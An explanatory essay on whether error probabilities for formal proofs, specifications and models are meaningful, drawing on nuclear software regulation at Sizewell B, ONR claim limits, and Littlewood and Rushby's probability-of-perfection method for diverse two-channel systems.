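# Whether the probability of an error in a proof, specification or model can be a meaningful number

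## What it means to put a probability on an error in a proof, specification or model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. A computer program usually checks the proof. A proof can cover all of a system's possible inputs, whereas tests cover only some of them. Engineers have verified compilers, compression libraries and other software this way. Anyone who relies on such a proof also relies on things it does not establish, and the people who assess dangerous machinery disagree about how to express the remaining doubt. Some put a probability on it. Others think that such a number has no proper basis, and prefer to remove the reasons for doubt one at a time or to describe their confidence in words. This dispute has arisen in nuclear power, aviation and physics, and more recently in AI.

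### Where doubt remains after a proof

Suppose a small program controls the inlet valve of a gas tank. Several times a second, the program reads a pressure sensor and commands the valve to open or shut. The engineers write a specification that requires the valve to be shut whenever the tank pressure is above 10 bar. They also write a model of the equipment, in which the sensor reports the true pressure and the valve carries out every command instantly. They prove from the program's text and this model that the specification holds, and a proof checker accepts the proof.

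The proof may be wrong because the checker has a bug and accepts a faulty step about the sensor's highest possible reading, and at that reading the program opens the valve. The specification may be wrong even though the proof is right, because someone copied the pressure limit from a different tank and the valve is open at 9 bar when this tank's maker rated it for 8. The model may be wrong even though the proof and the specification are both right, because grit in the pipe can jam the valve open after the program has sent the command to close it. The engineers hold the same certificate in all three cases.

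Errors of each kind have occurred in practice. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks every proof with a small core program called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a soundness bug in the kernel allows someone to obtain a certified proof of a falsehood, from which any statement follows. In July 2026 somebody published a supposed Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to a notice at the security site Openwall (2026), the Lean kernel and an independent checker both accepted it, and a reader traced it to a kernel bug three days later. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists further soundness bugs that people found with the help of AI systems. Even a flawless checker would rely on the assumption that the underlying mathematical theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,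 a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Specification errors are more common. A theorem about a number that is both below zero and above zero is easy to prove, since no such number exists. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a tool that looks for empty theorems of this sort. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial specification bugs in code that had already passed verification. Users of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, have found far fewer bugs than users of ordinary compilers. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) places the bugs they did find in the specification and in the unverified parts of the compiler, mostly the last stage, which prints the machine instructions.

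A model can be wrong about the machine or its surroundings. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a verified version of zlib, a compression library, was tested with generated inputs. Over 105 million runs, according to results from the post quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the application code showed no memory errors. The two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and one was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software layer on which the verified program ran. Proofs can never cover every assumption about the surroundings. *Igloo* (2020), which sets out a method for verifying distributed systems, says that formal proof cannot eliminate assumptions about an attacker's powers. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), researchers planted errors in verified models of games. Their two checking procedures rejected all 12 invalid proof certificates,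 but neither caught the errors planted in the models' rules. Because the researchers chose the errors, these counts show what a checker can detect, but not how often such errors arise naturally.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, ranked incorrect formalization as the greatest danger in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), followed by gaps in what the proof covers, with an unsound checker a distant third. He based the ranking on personal experience, and he knew of no false theorem that had come into wider use. The Lean bugs of 2026 weaken that last remark somewhat. They hardly change the ranking for an engineer who runs into a kernel bug by accident, but they matter more if someone writing a proof has a reason to look for one.

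### Two readings of probability

Software does not wear out, and a fault in it causes a failure every time circumstances trigger the fault. Rushby points out that the element of chance therefore lies in the circumstances. If the valve program goes wrong only at one rare sensor reading, its failure rate depends on how often that reading occurs. Statisticians call such chance variation in the world, like the fall of a coin, aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the world, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair, and more evidence can reduce it. Whether the limit in the valve's specification should have been 8 bar is an epistemic matter, because the limit is fixed and the engineers do not know whether it is right.

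On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion within a set of cases, called the reference class. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and the frequency of error in a single specification is also either 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, as saying that the "probability of death" of a single person "has no meaning at all for us". To get a figure between 0 and 1, an assessor has to group the specification with comparable ones. If 3 in 1,000 of those turned out to be wrong, the figure is 0.003.

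Specifications can be comparable in several respects. The valve's specification could be grouped with others from the same firm, with others for pressure equipment, or with others that a second team has reviewed. The error rate presumably differs between these groups, and the narrowest group contains only the valve's specification itself. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Littlewood and Rushby's proposal for verified software, discussed later, uses the class of programs that similar engineers might have written for the same task.

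The choice of reference class can greatly change the estimated probability of an error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses retractions of biomedical papers to estimate roughly how often scientific arguments are seriously flawed. The raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical estimate of the rate if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, roughly 16 to 160 times higher. It is also unclear whether biomedical papers are a suitable comparison for an argument in physics or engineering, and the paper acknowledges that error rates may differ between fields.

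The other reading makes probability a degree of belief. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The argument that such beliefs should obey the laws of probability goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a numerical example that can be applied to the valve. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.51 that the specification is right, and also 0.51 that it is wrong, will pay $1.02 for a pair of bets of which exactly one will pay $1, and so is certain to lose money. Mathematicians have shown that a set of beliefs is open to a sure loss of this kind exactly when it breaks the laws of probability. Beliefs that obey the laws are called coherent.

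Coherence is a weak constraint, since one assessor can give the specification a one-in-a-billion chance of error and another can give it 30% without either being incoherent. Strict subjectivists lack what the encyclopedia calls an "analogue of truth", a standard that separates good degrees of belief from bad ones. One candidate is calibration, which requires that about a tenth of the claims to which an assessor gives a 10% chance turn out to be true. Checking this requires a set of comparable cases, so a reference class must again be chosen. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem face every leading interpretation of probability, including the subjective one. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar reply to a proposal in medicine, arguing that calling the figure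 for one patient a degree of belief does not settle which facts about the patient should determine it.

The betting account has two further difficulties. First, a careful person may buy a bet on the specification only at a low price and sell it only at a high one. Some theorists then replace the single probability with a range, a method discussed later for self-driving cars. Second, the laws of probability assign probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideally coherent bettor would never doubt a valid proof, however long. An assessor can partly avoid this problem by treating the checker as a machine with a track record and asking how often machines of that kind accept bad proofs.

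### How doubt about the argument sets the result

Whichever reading an assessor adopts, the same piece of arithmetic connects doubt about an argument with the chance of failure. The argument for the valve, meaning the proof together with its specification and model, is either sound or unsound. A failure therefore happens in one of two ways, with a sound argument or with an unsound one, and the two probabilities add up. The probability that two things both hold equals the probability of the one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Hence:

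P(failure) = P(failure given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure given it is unsound) × P(unsound)

In a hypothetical case, the valve fails on one demand in a billion (10⁻⁹) if the argument is sound, because hardware occasionally breaks. The chance that the argument is unsound is one in a thousand (10⁻³), and in that case the valve fails on one demand in ten. The sound case contributes just under 10⁻⁹ to the overall probability of failure, and the unsound case contributes 10⁻⁴. The total is about 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred thousand times the figure from the engineers' analysis.

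| Figures | P(failure if sound) | P(unsound) | P(failure if unsound) | P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| A sound argument rules out all failure | 0 | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Half the doubt about the argument | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Errors in the argument do less harm | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |

Halving the doubt about the proof halves the result, but making the proof's own guarantee perfect doesn't visibly change it. The two products would be equal only if the doubt fell to about one in a hundred million. The last row is the example Ord and colleagues use for a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion.

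They answer two objections. One is that extra uncertainty might lower the risk as easily as raise it. That can happen with moderate risks, but a stated figure close to zero has almost no room to fall, so practically any allowance for error raises it. The other objection is that no argument can remove all doubt about itself, which would make the exercise hopeless. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both would have to be flawed at once.

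An assessor can also split the probability of error by source. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the probabilities that each is adequate. For a formal proof, the corresponding parts are the specification, the model and the proof. When the chances of error are small, they roughly add up, so the largest contributes most to the total. If the chance of error is 10⁻³ for the specification and 10⁻⁵ for the checker, a perfect checker would reduce the total by about 1%.

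The result of 10⁻⁴ mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and no valve in the example fails at that rate. Either the argument is sound and failures are vanishingly rare, or it is unsound and they are frequent. A hundred demands without a failure would therefore cut the probability that the argument is unsound from 10⁻³ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, provided that the error is equally likely to cause a failure on every demand. An error that appears only in some rare condition could go unnoticed in the same trial. If a thousand plants install the same program, they all share any error in it, so their failures may occur together.

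### Safety cases, and what to ask of a number

In many industries the argument takes the form of a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (quoted in Rushby (2020), *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*). "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers security and other properties. In the valve's safety case, the formal proof would be one item of evidence, alongside the tank's certificate and the test records. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case, such as the possibility that the valve jams. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, hold that confidence grows as engineers identify and eliminate defeaters, though nobody can know that the list is complete. Rushby also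 wants assessors to look for defeaters, but he would express the resulting confidence as a subjective probability that the software has no faults. He challenges those who reject probabilities for critical systems to give an equally credible account of how certification works.

Whether he is right may depend on the case. Three questions help to decide: what the number is a probability of, what evidence determines it, and whether using it improves decisions.

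People easily confuse the chance that a specification contains some error with the chance that it contains a dangerous one, or with the chance that the system fails on the next demand. These can differ by factors of thousands. Rushby reports that others have found flaws in his specifications, but that none invalidated his theorems. How much to trust a figure such as 10⁻³ also depends on whether it rests on a count of past errors, on trials of the system itself, or only on an expert's judgement.

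*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on the *Challenger* disaster and AI risk, argues that rough and contested expert probabilities are all anyone has when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is itself an option. That seems right for some choices. With the figures above, the valve's owner should pay for a second review of the specification before paying for a better proof checker, even if the doubt about the specification were ten times larger or smaller. A rule that accepts the valve only if its failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ depends far more on the exact number. An assessor who lowered the doubt about the argument from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ would turn a refusal into an acceptance, and supporting the lower figure from experience alone would take some hundreds of thousands of comparable arguments without a single error.

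## Sizewell B and the limits nuclear regulators set on software claims

In the early 1990s, British nuclear regulators had to judge a computer program against a numerical threshold. The operator of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor then under construction on the Suffolk coast, wanted software to run the reactor's main automatic protection system. A protection system monitors plant measurements such as temperature and pressure, and shuts down ("trips") the reactor when they go outside set limits. Engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly selected occasion when it is needed.

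### A program that nobody claimed was correct

Sizewell B has a software-based primary protection system and a hard-wired secondary one, and either can trip the reactor without the other. In Hansard (1989), a minister explains that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults". Only the software system would therefore protect against the rarest faults. Each system has four redundant channels and acts when two of them call for it, according to *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992). This voting works well against a broken sensor or circuit board, but does little about a programming error, because channels that run the same program on the same inputs will produce the same wrong result.

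The primary system's software ran to about 100,000 lines. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) attribute its size to useful extra functions, such as extensive self-testing of the hardware. At that size nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was correct, and the requirement became a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. A program can contain faults and still meet this requirement if conditions in the plant rarely trigger them.

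The arithmetic behind the figure appears in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide that the present British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, writes for its inspectors. The two systems together needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷, typically 10⁻³ from the primary and 10⁻⁴ from the secondary. Multiplying these assumes that the systems do not tend to fail on the same demands. The operator supported this assumption by pointing out that the secondary system was simple hardware. The 10⁻³ was therefore the software's share of a target, and evidence that the program met it had to come from elsewhere. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use without an acceptable safety case.

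Part of the evidence came from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward 1993) describes this work. The analysts used a tool called MALPAS, which translates source code into an intermediate language and can compare the result with a separate description in the same language. This comparison is close to formal verification. Ward also cites a paper by two engineers at Nuclear Electric, the operator, on showing that the program stored in memory chips is equivalent to its source code. Without such a check, analysis of the source code cannot reveal errors introduced by the compiler.

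The rest came from dynamic testing, in which engineers run the program on chosen inputs. An earlier edition of the guide, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), gives MALPAS and dynamic testing at Sizewell B as examples of checks that differ from the supplier's own. Static analysis can find a fault that no test triggers, but a clean result does not give a failure rate. Randomly selected tests can support a failure rate directly, but only under conditions that are hard to meet.

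### What failure-free tests can show

If the true pfd is p, the system passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, engineers choose n large enough that a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would have at most a 1% chance of passing every test. The same calculation gives the numbers below for other claims and confidence levels.

| Claimed pfd | Failure-free tests for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
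|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

ONR gives rounded versions of two of these figures, 46,000 tests for 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence and 7,000 at 50%. It wants 95% to 99% confidence when an operator argues that a system is good enough, but usually works with best estimates, at 50%, for a plant's overall risk analysis. The same 46,000 passes support 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50%, so a reader who sees either figure without its confidence level could misjudge the system by a factor of six or seven.

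The 99% is a property of the test procedure. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or worse would fail during at least 99 out of 100 such series, on average. To conclude that this particular system has a 99% probability of being better than 10⁻⁴, an assessor has to add a prior degree of belief. An assessor who starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely gets almost exactly 99%, but a different prior would give a different figure.

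All the figures assume that no test fails. If one fails, ONR requires the developers to correct the fault and retest the revised version. Strictly speaking, the revised version is a new program, so the tests the old version passed are only indirect evidence about it.

A pfd avoids some of the trouble with reference classes, because the comparable cases are demands on this one system and engineers can produce thousands of them, which nobody can do with comparable specifications. But the demands are simulated, and someone has to decide how often each kind should appear. ONR asks for tests selected at random in proportion to how often the plant will make each demand. Suppose the program mishandles one type of pressure surge that accounts for 1 in 1,000 real demands, and the test designers assumed it was 1 in 100,000. The true pfd is at least 10⁻³, yet the program has about a 63% chance of passing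 all 46,000 tests because none of them includes the surge.

The tests must also be independent, so engineers reset the system to the same state before each one. The tests can therefore miss a fault that builds up over weeks of continuous running.

Someone or something must also judge whether each response was right. Engineers call this judge an oracle, and ONR warns that creating one can be a challenge. With tens of thousands of tests, the oracle is usually another program, and its developers are likely to work from the same specification as the system's developers. An oracle based on the gas valve's mistaken specification would pass a program that shut the valve at the wrong pressure, however many tests were run. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle shares an error with the system, and the error causes failure on one demand in ten, this possibility alone adds 10⁻³ to the pfd, ten times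 the figure the tests appeared to establish.

ONR's 2008 instructions to its inspectors took account of this. A reactor protection system was to run on site for a long period, for example 12 months, before active commissioning, and engineers were to calculate its reliability from the results. Inspectors were to compare the calculated figure with the one they had already reached by judging the development methods. They were not to treat it as a measurement of reliability in service, because test inputs never match real ones in scope or distribution. If the tests gave a lower failure probability than the inspectors' judgement, the judged figure stayed the same. Otherwise, inspectors had to conclude that the development methods had been ineffective and revise the judged figure.

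### A number with a floor under it

A claim limit is the smallest failure probability an assessor will accept for a kind of system, whatever evidence the applicant offers. In its current guide, ONR sets the limit for any single computer-based safety system at a pfd of 10⁻⁴. ONR accepts that future advances in software engineering could support an adequate case for a lower figure, which inspectors would then assess.

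The limit is in the guide, which interprets a more general document, the *Safety Assessment Principles*. The current principles date from 2014 and were updated in 2020, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). The principle on computer-based safety systems, ESS.27, calls for "compliance with appropriate standards and practices" throughout the software's development, but contains no number. Its explanatory text divides the case into two parts. "Production excellence" covers how the supplier specified, built and tested the system. "Independent confidence-building" is an examination of the finished product by people outside the supplier's team. The text highly recommends statistical testing to support a numerical claim. Under a second principle, ERL.1, any reliability claim should allow for the system's novelty, relevant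 experience and uncertainty about operating conditions.

ONR's inspectors apply ESS.27 to any claim below 0.3 failures per demand, and the permitted claim depends on the system's safety class. Claims for class 3, the least demanding, start at 10⁻¹ and can reach 10⁻² with stronger evidence. Claims for class 2 start at 10⁻² and can reach 10⁻³. Only claims for class 1 can reach 10⁻⁴. An operator could get around these limits by claiming a tenfold reduction in risk for each of several minor computer systems and multiplying the reductions together, so ONR expects the combined claim for all such systems in one accident sequence to be no more than about a tenfold reduction.

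Regulators limit these claims because of common-cause failure, which ONR's *Glossary of terms* defines as the failure of two or more items "due to a single specific event or cause". Adding identical hardware protects against random breakdowns but not against a cause shared by all the copies, such as a programming error. The 2006 edition of the principles set the general limit for common-cause failure at 10⁻⁵. In its guide to that edition, ONR set a stricter limit for computers, allowing claims no lower than 10⁻⁴, because of their complexity and the state of techniques at the time.

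ONR plans to publish a new edition of its principles by the end of 2026. The draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) says that operators should manage the risk of systematic faults in programmable safety systems through good production and independent assessment. This principle, too, contains no number. Where an operator cannot demonstrate the reliability of one system, the draft suggests using diverse systems, each with a less demanding target. It replaces the term "computer-based" with "programmable" to cover configurable chips as well as conventional software, as ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document. The guide that contains the 10⁻⁴ limit is also due for review in December.

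### How other regulators treat the same doubt

ONR publishes a common position on safety-critical software that nuclear regulators from several countries maintain. It starts from the view that assessors cannot only verify and test the finished code, because the quality of the specification, design and coding process also affects the result. ONR cites the common position, among other published statements, in support of its 10⁻⁴ limit. It also quotes IEC 61513, an international standard for nuclear control systems, which describes software reliability as "usually a qualitative measure". ONR concludes that the case for software should rest mainly on methods that don't produce a probability, supported by statistical testing where appropriate.

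The argument has been more open in the United States. A 1997 National Research Council report on digital controls in nuclear plants described how software engineers disagreed about whether anyone can accurately assess the probability that software will fail, and even whether software fails randomly. The committee still preferred to include a software failure probability in a plant's risk analysis, because it judged that leaving software out would be worse.

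The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has concentrated on the design of the plant. Under a 1993 policy, applicants had to assume that a shared software error disabled a protection function and show that the plant could cope, using different equipment if necessary. In 2023 the Commission widened the policy so that applicants may use risk analysis to argue that other measures are enough. An applicant who does this must assign the shared error a probability, even if only a deliberately pessimistic one, and so faces the same question as the National Research Council's committee.

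British practice also relies on using different kinds of equipment. Despite much research, ONR still regards how to show that two complex computer systems will fail independently as an open question. Where a plant needs a pfd lower than 10⁻⁴, ONR expects a simple hardware-based second system. The UK HPR1000, a more recent reactor design, also has this arrangement. The company seeking approval found significant shortfalls in the production evidence for its main software platform and planned further work on them. ONR judged that a hardware-based secondary system gave adequate diversity.

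### Whether the cap is itself arbitrary

The cap is open to the same objection as the software failure probabilities it limits. If the evidence cannot establish a pfd of 10⁻⁵, it is hard to see what evidence establishes that claims should stop at 10⁻⁴. ONR does not derive the limit. It cites the maturity of current techniques, the complexity and novelty of the systems, and the published statements of other bodies, which are largely expert judgements too. The limit looks more like a convention than a measurement, since it was the same in 2023 as in 2008 although software tools changed considerably in between.

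In 2008 ONR described its limits as "a conservative and cautious approach" suited to the high standards of the nuclear sector, and it promised not to rule out a strong case for a lower figure. The reply has some force because the cap concerns what operators can justify. A program may well be better than 10⁻⁴, or even free of faults, without anyone being able to show it. The amount of testing needed to support a lower figure also partly justifies the cap. At 99% confidence, a claim of 10⁻⁵ would need about 460,000 failure-free tests, each with a realistic demand and a reliable verdict, and a claim of 10⁻⁹ would need billions.

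Doubts about the specification, the selection of tests and the oracle are a better argument for some limit. Passing more tests does not reduce these doubts, so they set a minimum for the overall failure probability, as doubt about the argument did for the valve. ONR does not derive its limit this way, and other assumptions would give a different minimum, but someone who disputes the exact figure can still reasonably accept that there is one.

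The exact limit on software claims matters more for some plants than for others. Sizewell B needed a combined pfd of 10⁻⁷. With a limit of 10⁻⁴ on the software, it would need a second system with a pfd of 10⁻³ or lower. With a limit of 10⁻⁵, it would still need a second system, but a pfd of 10⁻² would be enough. A plant that needed a pfd of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would need a second system if the limit were 10⁻⁴, but not if it were 10⁻⁵.

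The cap also obscures large differences in evidence. A short program with a machine-checked proof and a long one with 46,000 failure-free tests may both end up at 10⁻⁴. An operator who wants credit for the proof has to argue for an exception, which requires some way to turn the proof into a probability.

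## Littlewood and Rushby's probability that verified software is perfect

In 2000 Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, suggested a way to turn a proof into a probability. An assessor who refuses to accept that a program is free of dangerous faults may still be willing to say how likely it is to be free of them. Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea into a method for systems with two protective channels. The difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, where a simple hard-wired system backed up the software, had prompted the work.

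Safety targets for a plant are probabilities, whereas a proof is absolute. Testing can rarely support a probability of failure on demand below about 10⁻⁴, but some targets are far lower. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, cite a claim of 10⁻⁹ for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK EPR, a reactor design. They suggest that perfection can be easier to believe in than a tiny failure rate. Someone who claims a failure rate of one in a billion seems to concede that the program has faults, and must explain why they almost never cause a failure. A claim of perfection can rest on a design simple enough for its engineers to get right.

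### Perfect software and correct software

A program is correct if it does everything its specification requires. Littlewood and Rushby call a program perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. The valve program from the earlier example is correct but imperfect if its proof is valid but its specification sets a limit of 10 bar for a tank rated for 8 bar. A program that puts the wrong time on its log entries may be incorrect but still perfect. Littlewood and Rushby take the list of critical failures from the system's safety case because detailed software requirements are often wrong. Anyone who claims that a program is perfect is therefore also claiming that the requirements for avoiding those failures are right.

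Any particular program is either perfect or imperfect, so Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of imperfection over all the programs that engineers might have written for the same task with the same methods. It is the chance that a program drawn at random from this population is imperfect. The probability of failure on demand (pfd), by contrast, is the chance that one given program fails on a randomly selected demand.

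An assessor can use this figure even for a single program. Only an imperfect program can fail, so the chance that the program fails on the next demand is no higher than the probability that it is imperfect. If 1 in 10,000 such programs is imperfect, that chance is at most 10⁻⁴, even if every imperfect program fails on every demand.

Perfection also bears directly on whether a system will ever fail, which a plant's owner often wants to know. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁴ to be 99% confident that a system will survive 100 demands, about 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 demands, and about 10⁻⁶ for 10,000. An assessor who is 99% confident that the system is perfect can be at least 99% confident that it will survive any number of demands.

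### Why the two probabilities multiply

Suppose the owner of the gas tank adds a second means of protection. Channel A is the existing program, which has grown to include self-tests, alarms and remote control. Channel B is a few dozen lines of code with its own pressure sensor and valve. Its only function is to close that valve when the pressure passes the limit. Either valve can shut off the gas, so the tank is in danger only if both channels fail on the same demand.

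Multiplying the two channels' pfds is an unsafe way to estimate how often both fail. Experiments with independently written programs have shown that some demands are harder than others and tend to defeat both programs. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is a sudden surge, and each channel fails on 1 surge in 10 and on nothing else. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³, and multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶. But even if the channels fail independently during surges, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often. To correct for this, an assessor would have to know how strongly the difficult demands for A and B coincide, and engineers can rarely measure that.

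Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking whether B is imperfect, and ignoring how often it fails. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Suppose for now that the assessor knows both numbers. There are four possibilities on any demand:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | The system may fail |

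Three of the four contribute nothing to the probability of failure, which leaves:

P(system fails) = P(system fails given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect)

An imperfect B might still work on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for that, and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The first factor then becomes 1, and the equation becomes an upper bound:

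P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

By the rule for two things both holding, the right-hand side equals P(A fails given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect). Whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole program and does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand, which remains pA. Hence:

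P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Suppose pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻². In 100,000 trials, each with a freshly drawn program for B and a freshly drawn demand, A fails in about 100. B is imperfect in about one of those 100, because a demand that makes A fail, such as a sudden surge, has no influence on which program the engineers wrote for B. The system therefore fails in at most about 1 trial in 100,000.

Like the valve's overall 10⁻⁴ in the earlier example, this 10⁻⁵ is an average over cases where B is perfect and cases where it is not, but the actual tank has only one program for B. A system that failed independently with probability 10⁻⁵ on each demand would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 demands. For the tank that chance is at most 1%, because it can fail only if B is imperfect.

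### Why a valid proof cannot take the place of perfection

It would be convenient to replace "B is perfect" with "B has a valid proof", since engineers can produce a proof and check it. The derivation then fails. A perfect B keeps the tank safe whenever A fails, but a B with a valid proof may not, because its specification may be wrong. If the specification gives the 10-bar limit for the 8-bar tank, B leaves its valve open at 9 bar, and A may well do the same. The bound then needs a further term:

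P(system fails) ≤ pA × P(B has no valid proof) + P(A and B both fail although B's proof is valid)

The added term is the chance that two channels fail on the same demand, which the method was meant to avoid estimating.

Littlewood and Rushby's second reason is that doubt about a specification is epistemic, because further study can settle whether it is right, whereas this stage of the derivation deals only with chance. This reason is weaker, because further study of B could also reveal whether B is perfect. They can treat perfection as a matter of chance only because they imagine B as a random draw from a population. The missing guarantee alone rules out the substitution. A proof still helps to show that pB is small, together with evidence that the specification captures the critical requirements and that B has passed its tests.

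A probability of perfection cannot cover every doubt about a model of the world either. On 12 May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled rapidly. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers required. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a rule of this kind fits the world better on some occasions than on others, so an assessor should measure its reliability rather than include it in a probability of perfection. If both channels depend on the rule, the assessor cannot simply multiply the doubt about it by pA.

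### The assessor's beliefs and the errors both channels share

In practice no assessor knows pA or pB exactly, so Littlewood and Rushby average the product pA × pB over the assessor's beliefs about the pair. If the beliefs about the two numbers are independent, the result is PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB. The result is higher than this if the assessor thinks that a poor A and a poor B tend to occur together. For example, an assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B too.

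The difference can be large. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 1% chance that the developers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, pA is 0.1 and pB is 0.5. Otherwise, they are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The averages of pA and pB are about 0.0011 and 0.006, and multiplying them gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The correct figure, the average of pA × pB, is 5 × 10⁻⁴. This is roughly 75 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a misunderstanding.

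Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound source of such dependence is concern about faults common to both channels, which may lie in shared equipment or in how people interpreted the requirements. They conclude that difficult demands should not also make the beliefs dependent, because a machine-checked proof covers easy and difficult demands equally. This argument is less convincing if the assessor is unsure how hard the whole task is, since a hard task makes both failures of A and faults in B more likely.

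Their solution is to set aside a probability, C, for the existence of a shared fault, and to assume the worst if there is one. A is then certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect, so the system fails on every demand. With the remaining probability, 1 − C, the beliefs about the channels are independent. When C is small, 1 − C is close to 1, and the bound simplifies to:

P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB

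On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the aircraft used the outputs of whichever was rated healthier. The chosen computer calculated the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a single mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health, which more reliable programming of either channel would not have corrected.

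Littlewood and Rushby think C could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷ if it covered only shared faults, because the channels share little equipment and their common requirements are the few critical ones in the safety case. They nevertheless use 10⁻⁵, a figure taken from British regulators' claim limits, which leaves room for any remaining dependence between the assessor's beliefs about A and B. Their formula thus justifies claim limits in a way that ONR's own guidance does not. A minimum value for C prevents an assessor from setting it so low that treating the two channels separately is no longer safe.

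The first row below gives Littlewood and Rushby's own worked example. The second follows a textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, which explicitly counts misunderstood requirements as part of C.

| C | PA | PB | PA × PB | Bound on the system's pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
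| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

With PA and PB both at 10⁻⁴, the channels together contribute 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of the contribution from shared faults, so improving B's proof further would barely change the bound. From the first row to the third, PB falls by a factor of 100 and PA by a factor of 10, but the bound only halves.

Littlewood and Rushby offer two interpretations of this result. One is that people should be sceptical of claims of extreme reliability, especially those that depend on a very low probability of shared faults. The other is that their use of C is too crude, because it combines real shared faults, which may be very unlikely, with dependence between beliefs.

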